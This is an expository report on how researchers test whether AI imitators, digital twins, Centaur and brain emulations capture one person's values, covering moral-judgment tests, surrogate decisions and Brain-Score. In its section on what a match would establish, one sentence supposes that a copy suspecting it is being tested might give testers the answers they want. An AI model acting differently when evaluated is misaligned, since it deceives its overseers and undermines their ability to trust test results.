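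Peng and colleagues didn't divide the correlation by the participants' consistency, so noise accounts for some of its low value, but probably not most. Even if noise limited a perfect model to a correlation of 0.8, the twins' correlation would be only a quarter of that.

When the twins were wrong, their answers tended to shift toward the language model's defaults. On average, a full twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it was copying. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more likely than the people they copied to say that people can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. If an imitator of Ines is kind in a situation her records don't cover, the kindness may come from the language model it was built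 on. In Park's economic games, however, the agents tended to pick whichever choice earned the most money, so the bias isn't always toward kindness.

Better information can reduce this drift. In the 2026 revision, Park's agents with both interviews and survey answers agreed with their own participant on 73 percent of questions and with a generic agent on 64 percent. Agents with only demographic facts agreed more often with the generic agent. These were standard survey questions, however, and Park and colleagues didn't run their agents on the 19 new studies. Peng and colleagues tried several newer language models, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

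This may be good enough for many commercial purposes, such as market research. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from existing survey panels, treats every twin as an incomplete representation and aims for behavior that "could have been observed by a similar person". That standard is too weak for someone who wants to preserve Ines's values, because a similar person might have let the brother be evicted.

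### Centaur and the missing instructions

Centaur imitates people in general rather than particular individuals. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices people made in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They wrote out the experiments in plain English, including each participant's choices. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Many come from "bandit" tasks, in which a player repeatedly picks between options that pay out at different, unknown rates.

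The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored Centaur by the probability it gave to each choice a person made. The average negative logarithm of that probability was 0.44, or a typical probability of $e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$. The typical probability was about 0.57 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks, and 0.56 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did well on experiments missing from Psych-101, including a familiar task with a new cover story about magic carpets and a bandit task with three options instead of two. It predicted people's answers to logic questions from a law school admission test better than Llama did, even though the researchers had deliberately left that kind of problem out of the training data.

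Binz and colleagues also reported that training on behavior made Centaur's internal activity more like the brain's. Using brain scans of 94 people making choices, they fitted a statistical model to predict each brain region's activity from Centaur's internal activity on the same task. These predictions were consistently better than ones based on Llama. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage in correlation was only 0.007, with a confidence interval that began at 0.0002.

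Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, showed that neither result requires Centaur's training. Other language models, given only a description of the decision task, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models without task-specific training also aligned closely with the brain scans. They point out that a model and a brain can show similar patterns because they are doing the same task, even if they do it differently. They call inferring a humanlike mechanism from humanlike output the "ascription fallacy". This mistake is especially likely with Centaur because its developers trained it to match human output.

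Other critics examined what Centaur used to make its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it had done best and replaced the instructions with one to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed this instruction would have stopped resembling the participants, who had never seen it. Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialized models did on all four tasks. On two of the four, it did so even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices. A separate reanalysis, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat themselves.

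This shortcut works because, in the main test, Centaur is given all of the person's earlier choices before each prediction. If someone switches once in 100 choices, a program that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of 99 predictions right without any information about what the person wants. It would do equally well on people left out of the training data, so testing on them doesn't reveal the shortcut.

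Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur continue from its own choices instead of a human record. In one task, the first of two options paid out 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, until the odds switched after 50 rounds. People and animals usually switch to the better option within several rounds. Centaur shifted toward it only weakly, and in some runs it stuck with the old option to the end. Plain Llama, which was worse at predicting the next choice, came closer to the expected switch. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from human players. Centaur also made many more errors than people do on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players work out a hidden sorting rule and must notice when it changes.

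For a test of shared values, the failure to switch is more informative than the high prediction score. Someone who wants the reward and someone acting out of habit behave alike until the reward moves. Then the first will follow it, but the second may not. A tester who kept telling a copy of Ines what the real Ines had just done could easily miss this difference.

Some evidence supports Centaur's defenders. Binz and colleagues also ran it on its own choices, and in a bandit task that measures exploration, it earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how choices changed from round to round, and found that Centaur didn't behave like the participants. Both findings can be true because different strategies can produce similar averages. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted best with the original instructions,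 so it wasn't ignoring them completely. In May 2026, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who had worked on neither study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the broader program was "not refuted", though he thought the burden of proof had shifted. Centaur's developers had not replied to the outlet's questions before publication.

Critics told Science (2025) that Centaur could exceed human limits by recalling far too many digits and responding with superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model without such flaws might predict behavior successfully but explain nothing about it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, and says it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

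That makes Centaur a disappointing theory of the mind but a useful baseline. It shows that a model can predict choices across many experiments while missing what the experiments were about. Such a baseline is also becoming easier to build. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found that several families of smaller models fitted people's choices in a bandit task about as well as Centaur did. Centaur is a weaker baseline for individuals. Psych-101 includes little about how participants differ in personality or background, and when Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, the twins performed worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

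### A test battery for emulations

Linssen and Koene propose a much broader set of tests for whole-brain emulations. Testers would first compare how often the simulated neurons fire, how the gaps between their spikes are distributed, which neurons tend to fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Some of these checks catch engineering errors. For example, if a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons can fire in unison when real ones wouldn't.

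The whole simulated person would next take standard psychological tests. These include navigating mazes, rotating shapes mentally, retelling stories and remembering a letter from several steps earlier in a sequence. They also include the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur did badly on. Other tests cover physical skills, such as typing or playing an instrument, and social skills, such as working out what someone else believes. Finally, the testers would ask about specific personal memories and the original's field of expertise.

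An imitator has no simulated neurons, so it couldn't take the first group of tests, but it might do well on many of the others. An interview agent can answer questions about any memory in its transcript, so a fair memory test would need to use events that the original recorded privately and kept out of the material used to build either copy. Scores can also be too high. Peng's twins, for example, correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong.

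Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient", partly because nobody knows which tests are essential, which ones duplicate each other, or what score should count as a pass. Researchers can't yet interpret most neural activity, so they may not know what a match in spike patterns implies about the person. Some biological processes could affect behavior so subtly that only a test designed to detect the effect would reveal it. The choice of tests also depends on social norms and on which sources of information people trust, and both will change. Linssen and Koene also expect uploading itself to alter a person's desires and goals, which would make later comparisons harder to interpret.

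Their argument concerns the fidelity of a whole person. For values alone, the battery has a more basic weakness, because it mostly measures abilities and includes very little about what a person wants. Ines's memory for letters has no bearing on whether she would pay her brother's rent. Prosocial behavior is on the list, but it is one item among dozens, and Park's agents failed to predict this kind of behavior for individuals even after a two-hour interview.

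A model may not need to pass most of these tests to share someone's values. If a stroke damaged Ines's memory and sense of direction, she would fail many of them but might care about the same people as before. A copy with the same deficits would emulate the healthy Ines poorly, but it could still have her motives.

Giving an imitator the same tests would at least show how much the brain data contributed. Brunet makes a similar comparison with Park's results, subtracting the demographic agents' score from the interview agents' score to estimate how much the interview added. If a brain-derived copy of Ines scored 0.95 on a survey and an imitator with all her letters scored 0.92, only the 0.03 difference would count in favor of the brain data. Even a large difference could come from better memories or more realistic mistakes, so the testers would need to check whether it appeared on questions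 where Ines's motives affected the answer.

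## Do moral-judgment tests measure what moves a person to act?

The test battery for emulations covers very little of what a person cares about, but psychologists have other tests for that. Most of them describe a moral problem and record what the respondent thinks is right. Someone could give a copy of Ines the same tests and compare its answers with hers. Her answers are good evidence of her values only if they stay much the same from week to week, are somewhat related to what she does, and differ from her neighbors' answers.

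### The main tests and how researchers score them

The best-known moral-judgment tests are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had participants rate the sacrifice in a footbridge dilemma and five other dilemmas from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". Researchers usually call an answer that favors the sacrifice "utilitarian", because the sacrifice produces the better total outcome, and an answer that opposes it "deontological", because refusing respects a rule against harming people.

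If Ines answers 6, she counts as a deontologist under those labels. But she might have answered 6 because she thinks killing is wrong, because she doubts that a body would stop a trolley, or because she freezes in every emergency. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes treating "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological, because this builds a disputed theory of moral thinking into the scoring. The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews, is designed to separate three influences on an answer: concern for consequences, concern for moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Researchers vary each dilemma so that acting sometimes does more harm than good, and a moral rule sometimes requires action. Someone who chooses to do nothing in every version probably has a general preference for inaction.

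The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at MIT, collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Its scores are differences in probability. If people spare the young 75 percent of the time and the old 25 percent, the preference for youth scores 0.5. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) measured the distance between models' and people's scores on nine such preferences by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A model that differed from people by 0.2 on every preference would be $\sqrt{9 \times 0.2^2} = 0.6$ away. The closest version of GPT-4 was 0.6 away from people, and Claude 3 Opus was 1.2 away. These are distances from an average over people, so a small distance doesn't mean that a model resembles any particular person.

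The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers general principles rather than particular cases. It has 30 items, six for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), respondents rate each item from 0 to 5, and their average ratings for the five foundations make up their profile. If Ines rates the six care items 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 and 4, her care score is 4.5.

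Finally, researchers have people rate short descriptions of everyday behavior. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios that combine 37 behaviors with 15 places, such as reading in church or crying on a bus. Participants rated each from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Many of the scenarios concern manners more than morals.

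### How much do answers change in a week?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. They changed the characters' names the second time to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched between favoring and opposing the sacrifice. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

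People with stable moral judgments can still change an answer for a good reason, but the new answer should then last. To test this, the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third session. The odds of a rating changing between the second and third sessions were about three times as high if it had already changed between the first and second. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changes. Some of the other changes may be measurement error, because people may not think as hard about a questionnaire as about a real decision.

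The Moral Foundations Questionnaire isn't clearly more stable over time than dilemmas that force people to choose between two bad outcomes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study in which the retest correlations for its five foundations ran from 0.68 to 0.82 and another in which they ran from 0.46 to 0.75. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas directly with two moral questionnaires and found them about equally stable.

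This limits how well a copy can score, as with brain recordings. Even a perfect model of everyone's stable opinions would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.66} \approx 0.81$ with answers from a single session. The third session also suggests a more demanding test, because some people seem to waver on particular dilemmas. A good copy of Ines should waver on the same ones she does.

People are inconsistent about more realistic choices too. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 1,410 participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) collected such choices from people over ten sessions and fitted models of their preferences to different sessions. The models' predictions differed significantly, so a copy of Ines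 fitted to her answers in March might not predict her answers in April.

Asking people to explain a moral judgment can change it. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. These changes look more like reflection than noise. A copy that shared the values Ines holds on reflection would have to respond to such questions as she does. Comparing its completed questionnaire with hers can't show whether it would.

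People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues) showed in six studies that which of two actions people judge more moral can depend on how researchers ask them to compare the two. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* found that adding a detailed scenario made people more likely to say they would sacrifice someone but didn't affect whether they judged the sacrifice acceptable. Language models are also sensitive to wording, some more than others. When *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models an alternate form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the consistency of their answers was 0.85 for Centaur and 0.41 for one version of Google's Gemma. Testers would therefore need to give Ines and her copy several versions of each question and check whether rewording shifts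 their answers in the same direction.

### Do people do what they say they would?

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what they do. They had students rate ten such dilemmas. One or two weeks later, each student came to a lab and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterward. A separate group of students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

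In the real version, 84 percent of the 192 students pressed the button, while only 66 percent of the students who read about it said they would. Support for sacrifice in the ten dilemmas predicted what students said they would do with imaginary mice, but it didn't significantly predict what the other group did with real ones. The personality measures, which covered empathy, moral identity and psychopathic traits, didn't significantly predict the real choices either.

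That widely discussed result is weaker than it looks. In the hypothetical version, each extra point of support for sacrifice multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. In the real version the figure was 1.35, but the reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.7, so the data are compatible with no link or with one as strong as in the hypothetical version. A Bayesian analysis favored no link by a factor of 5.6, but it started from an assumption that allowed for very large effects, which makes a small effect look more like none. On average, the students thought there was a 55 percent chance that no shock would come, though accounting for their doubts didn't change the results.

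Bostyn and other researchers later ran a similar experiment with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people get a painful electric shock or give it to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" the real choices, according to its abstract. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for a general audience, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

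Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that people's answers to hypothetical trolley problems were linked to the choices they made four to five years later with real money at stake. He recruited 301 people who had answered the hypothetical problems and gave them versions that threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses instead of lives. People who had always saved the larger number were more likely to save the larger number of bonuses, and people who had failed to act when acting would have done less harm were more likely to fail to act again. The evidence was weaker for those who had pulled the lever when it did no good. The stakes were low, and a link found across 301 people may still be a poor guide to how any one of them would act.

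It is also unclear whether values produced this link. Cognitive reflection, measured with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, was the personal trait that best predicted the choices about bonuses. Dickinson suggests it might connect the two sets of choices. But people who scored high were more likely than others to be utilitarian about real bonuses and less likely to be utilitarian about imaginary lives, so cognitive reflection can't be the whole explanation.

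Other studies have found that people behave worse than they say they would. Bostyn and colleagues cite an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the harm were real than when they were imaginary. Generosity is also hard to predict, as the results of Park's interview agents in the economic games showed. The evidence therefore supports only a weak connection between moral judgment and action. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because people have no experience of such situations and misjudge how they would react, or because they answer hypothetical questions partly to look good.

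### The same button, pressed for different reasons

Even a perfect prediction of who presses the button wouldn't reveal why they press it. In hypothetical dilemmas, students with more psychopathic traits tended to support sacrifice more (a correlation of 0.24), presumably because harming the victim bothered them less. Other students may have supported it because they cared about the five people. Both groups would get the same high score on a questionnaire. With the real mice, psychopathic traits had no meaningful relationship to the choice, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that people pressed the button out of concern for the greater good. But they inferred this motive from the lack of a correlation and didn't measure it directly.

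The participants who gave shocks to people reported motives that the usual labels don't cover. Some thought it was worse to suffer alone than with someone else. Others didn't want to be responsible and preferred to leave it to fate. A participant who let the pair get the shock for either reason would get the same label, "deontological", as one who did so because they thought it was wrong to hurt someone deliberately.

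After everyone had watched the shocks, the experimenters gave them the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. This second round is more informative than the first because it separates motives that had led to the same choice. Someone who only wants fewer people hurt should choose to have the single person shocked both times, whereas someone who also cares about fairness may spare that person the second time. If Ines switched and her copy didn't, the testers would have found a difference that the matching first choices had hidden, though they would still need to repeat the test to rule out noise.

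### The average person and Ines

*Can AI language models replace human participants?*, published in 2023 by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, compared human moral judgments with those of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. The model rated 464 short scenarios, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human rating, which made moral judgment look easy to copy. But the model and people could still disagree when a scenario set one intuition against another. For instance, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. Dillion and colleagues cautioned that a language model could act as only one participant and captured averages better than differences between people.

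Later studies have found more problems behind such correlations. Grizzard and colleagues compared the same model and the newer GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 scenarios, and the correlations were again high. But Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the AI and human ratings clearly differed on 52 of the 60. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 scenarios and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. A correlation can be high despite these differences because it measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

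Strimling and colleagues measured the size of the errors instead. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each everyday scenario, and its estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of their 555 human participants. Three other models did better than at least 96 percent of the participants. Some estimates were oddly wrong, such as 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. Predicting the average this well is impressive, but it would be a bad sign in a copy of one person, because a copy that close to the average would not be behaving like any of the 555 participants.

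Suppose everyone in Ines's town agrees about kicking dogs, jumping queues and returning wallets, but they disagree about whether to report a brother to the police for a small theft. Half of them, including Ines, rate reporting him 1 out of 9, and the other half rate it 8.

| | Ines | A faulty copy of Ines | The town's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumping a queue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
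| Returning a lost wallet | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reporting a brother for a small theft | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Correlation with the town's average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |

The faulty copy's answers correlate with the town's averages slightly better than Ines's do, even though the copy would turn in her brother. A model that predicted every average exactly would have a correlation of 1, but it would be wrong by 3.5 points about every resident on the only question that divides the town. Adding more questions on which everyone agrees would push both Ines's and the copy's correlations closer to 1 without making the copy any more like her.

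A test for individuals needs questions whose answers differ more between people than between one person's sessions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* measures both kinds of variation in language models by having a model fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire repeatedly as each of 100 characters. One score measures how much the answers vary between characters, and another measures how much they vary when the same character answers again. Taking the same two measurements on real people would show which questions could tell individuals apart.

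Another approach is to check whether a model reproduces a person's inconsistencies. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested predictions of people's answers to 25 dilemma questions, including five pairs that mirrored each other. The researchers recorded whether the person took the same stance on both questions in a pair, whether the prediction did, and how often the prediction got both stances right. The paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". Knowing that someone is warm and conscientious doesn't settle what they would do in a particular dilemma.

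In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave people and five language models a story about a doctor who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. People and most of the models rated the doctor's character higher for reporting. People didn't rate the doctor who reported the fraud as more eager to help others, but every model did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also rated that doctor as more hostile toward the colleague, while the models mostly didn't. These ratings concern the doctor's motives, not the respondents' own. Still, they show that two respondents can reach the same verdict with quite different views of the doctor's motives, which could affect a later decision about whether to trust the doctor.

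### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When a patient can't communicate, doctors commonly ask a relative to act as a surrogate and choose the treatment the patient would have chosen, so they rely on the relative's guess about the patient's values. Researchers test such guesses by asking people who can still answer what treatment they would want in a given situation, such as needing a ventilator after a severe stroke, and having their surrogates predict the answers. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies and found that surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

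Since relatives predict patients' choices so poorly, several bioethicists have proposed computer programs called patient preference predictors. The original proposal was to survey many people about the treatments they would want and predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age and sex. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing and past decisions instead. Such a model would be what this report calls a behavioral imitator.

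Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that guessing the most common preference predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did. A program that predicts patients' choices could therefore match the surrogates' accuracy without any information about the individual patient. To show that it had learned one person's values, researchers would have to test its predictions for patients who wanted something unusual.

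One objection is that even an accurate prediction from group statistics is the wrong kind of basis for a decision about an individual. Sharadin (2018) compares relying on one to convicting a defendant because most people in the same group are guilty. Training on the patient's own words partly answers this, but the program may fill gaps with the language model's defaults, as Peng's digital twins did. Another objection is that some patients care who decides, and would prefer a daughter's wrong choice to a program's correct one. The tests themselves are also a problem, because healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses may not match what they would want once they were ill.

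For this purpose, the program may not need to share the patient's motives. If it reliably picks the treatment the patient would have picked, most people would probably want the doctors to take its answer into account. But motives do matter for a copy that is supposed to act on Ines's behalf for years, in situations nobody has foreseen.

### What a match would establish about a copy

Suppose researchers give Ines and her copy all of these tests several times. The copy's answers match hers as closely as her own answers match from one session to the next, including on the questions that divide her town, and are closer to hers than to any neighbor's. The researchers could reasonably conclude that the copy has Ines's moral opinions, at least the ones she is willing to state. They could rule out that its opinions had shifted toward the average person's, or that it was so badly damaged that its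 opinions no longer made sense. Because stated opinions have some connection to action, they could also be a little more confident that the copy would act as she would.

Testers couldn't conclude from these results that the copy's opinions move it to act. An imitator trained on enough of Ines's letters and old questionnaires might get the same results, and a copy could have the right opinion about her brother's eviction without being troubled by it. A copy that suspected it was being tested might also give the answers its testers wanted to hear.

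In the mouse experiment, students who had supported sacrifice in the hypothetical dilemmas pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable, even though their earlier answers didn't reliably predict whether they would press it. So the testers could also check whether the copy hesitates over the same choices as Ines. An imitator could learn to hesitate too, so the testers would also want to know whether the copy's hesitation came from the same process as hers.

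A mismatch would also be hard to interpret. If what Ines says about trolleys is only modestly related to what she does, a copy could disagree with her about trolleys and still pay her brother's rent. The mismatch might also come from errors in the parts of the model that handle language or imagine unfamiliar situations. Worms and flies can't take these tests, so for the only animals whose complete wiring researchers have mapped and simulated, the evidence has to come from behavior and brain activity.

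## What does it show when a model predicts brain activity?

The tests so far compare what a copy and its original say or do. Researchers can also compare what happens inside them, and this works for a fish as well as for Ines. The usual measure is neural predictivity, or how accurately a model predicts brain activity it wasn't fitted to. A high score means that something in the model varies as the brain does, which a questionnaire can't show. How much this reveals about values depends on how tightly the score constrains the model's inner workings and on which parts of the brain were recorded.

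### How Brain-Score works

The best-known benchmark, Brain-Score, ranks artificial neural networks by how closely they match primate brains and behavior. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, assumed that the networks with the most brain-like activity also have the most brain-like mechanisms. The benchmark began with object recognition, which depends on the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that carries signals from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Most of the networks learned to recognize objects from labeled photographs, without any brain data. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) requires a network to take in images, consist of neuron-like units, and be able to attempt the same tasks as the animals. The network's builders must also commit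 to which layer stands for which brain area.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes how to score a model's predictions of brain activity. For the visual areas V4 and IT, macaques viewed 2,560 images while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. Modelers show the network the same images and measure the activity of each unit in a chosen layer. For each recording site, they fit a linear map that predicts the site's response as a weighted sum of the units' activity. They choose the weights using 90 percent of the images, predict the responses to the other 10 percent, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. They do this ten times and divide the result by the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows.

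Suppose a layer has only two units, $A$ and $B$, and the fitted map for one neuron is $4 + 4A + 8B$ spikes per second. The modelers test the map on four images they didn't use for fitting.

| Image | $A$ | $B$ | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| Face | 1 | 1 | 16 | 12 |

Both sets of responses average 10. The predictions differ from that average by −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the recordings by −2, −6, 6 and 2. Multiplying these differences image by image and adding them up gives 48, and the squared differences add up to 80 in each column, so the correlation is

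$$\frac{48}{\sqrt{80 \times 80}} = 0.6.$$

If noise in the recordings limits even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.8, a network with a correlation of 0.6 has a corrected score of $0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75$.

A real layer has thousands of units, so the map has many adjustable weights. The linear maps in Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, had 230 million parameters on average. Fitting the maps to more brain recordings raised the scores more than enlarging the networks or training them further did. A high score therefore shows that a linear map can extract the neuron's response from the network's activity, but the network itself may not use that information.

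### Comparing patterns of similarity

Two other common measures don't require fitting any weights. In representational similarity analysis, researchers check whether the network and the brain respond to the same images in similar ways. They calculate the dissimilarity between two images by correlating the activity patterns the images produce and subtracting the result from 1. If images of a dog and a wolf produce patterns that correlate at 0.9, their dissimilarity is 0.1. They do this for every pair of images, once in the brain and once in the network, and then correlate the two sets of dissimilarities.

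Centered kernel alignment is closely related. Let $X$ be a table of the network's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same kind of table for the recorded neurons. After shifting every column so that it averages zero, researchers calculate

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert},$$

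where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match apart from their overall scale, and 0 if no unit's activity correlates with any neuron's.

Neither measure tests whether a person likes or dislikes something. The brains of a dog breeder and a man terrified of dogs could both respond to dogs and wolves in much the same way.

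### How high are the scores?

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of different designs and sizes. As they used more computing power, the networks' match to the brain leveled off, approaching 0.48 of the maximum. The match to behavior, based on which objects the networks and the primates confused, kept rising along a curve that approaches 1, even after the match to the brain had nearly stopped improving.

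Scores on other recordings vary widely. In the 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues, noise-corrected scores were 0.80 to 0.85 for electrodes in macaque visual cortex, 0.46 to 0.72 for human fMRI scans, and 0.23 to 0.45 for EEG and MEG, which pick up brain signals from outside the skull. The researchers also trained some networks further on brain recordings, which makes those networks brain-derived in a weak sense. One network's average score rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognizing objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. Apart from the fitted maps, nearly all of its ability to predict brain activity had come from learning to recognize photographs.

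Networks trained without brain data therefore set the baseline here, as interview agents do for behavioral tests.

Some researchers compare a network's score with how well one brain predicts another. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) report that the best models reach about 90 percent of that level in macaque IT and in mouse visual cortex. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 networks on scans of ten people watching three-second videos. In almost every visual area, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

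Rankings also change with the measure. According to *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, a hand-built model from 1999 called HMAX does at least as well as the most modern networks at modeling V1, and comes first when researchers compare patterns of similarity. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined 80 models on 69 of Brain-Score's measures and found that the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Because Brain-Score averages its results, differences in behavior explained 95 percent of the variation in overall rank, and neural predictivity explained 33 percent. The overall score may therefore be mostly another behavioral test.

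### The dispute over what the scores mean

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and several colleagues made a more basic objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). The scores are correlations, and researchers rarely run the controlled experiments that would show what produces them. If most of the dogs in a set of images stand on grass, a network that responds to grass could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to dogs.

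Malhotra and Bowers later argued that image backgrounds account for too much of the networks' success at predicting IT. Feather and colleagues reply that IT neurons respond to more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should too. They add that a controlled experiment can be one of the measures in a benchmark. The reply about backgrounds seems right to me about IT, but it also supports Bowers's general point, because it took other experiments to find out what IT neurons respond to, and a predictivity score couldn't have shown this.

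Critics also worry that researchers will tune their networks to do well on the benchmark without making them more like brains. Feather and colleagues answer that scores have mostly leveled off or fallen, which isn't what successful tuning would produce.

The two sides are now closer than they might appear. Schrimpf, who began Brain-Score as a doctoral project, and two co-authors caution in the 2026 study that "improved predictivity alone does not establish mechanistic correspondence".

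### Replacing the brain with a known network

Real recordings can't show whether a high score identifies the right mechanism, because nobody knows the brain's mechanism in full. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced the brain with six artificial networks of well-known design, using each in turn as the target. They showed the target 3,200 images of the kind Brain-Score uses, recorded the activity of 3,000 units from each layer, and scored all six designs as candidate models. The correct candidate had the same design as the target but, in all but one case, had started its training from different random weights.

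The correct design usually ranked first, but for several layers in three of the six networks, the linear-map score put a wrong design on top. One of the three, ResNet18, sends signals only forward, yet for some layers the best match was CORnet-S, which has feedback loops. A neuroscientist who trusted that score would have wrongly concluded that the "brain" had feedback connections. Centered kernel alignment ranked the correct design first every time, though some wrong ones came close.

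Han and colleagues made the task easier than it would be with a real brain. Their targets had no noise, and the correct model was always among the candidates. They also sampled far more densely than neuroscientists can. They estimate that matching the coverage of real recordings would have meant sampling between 1 and 200 units per layer.

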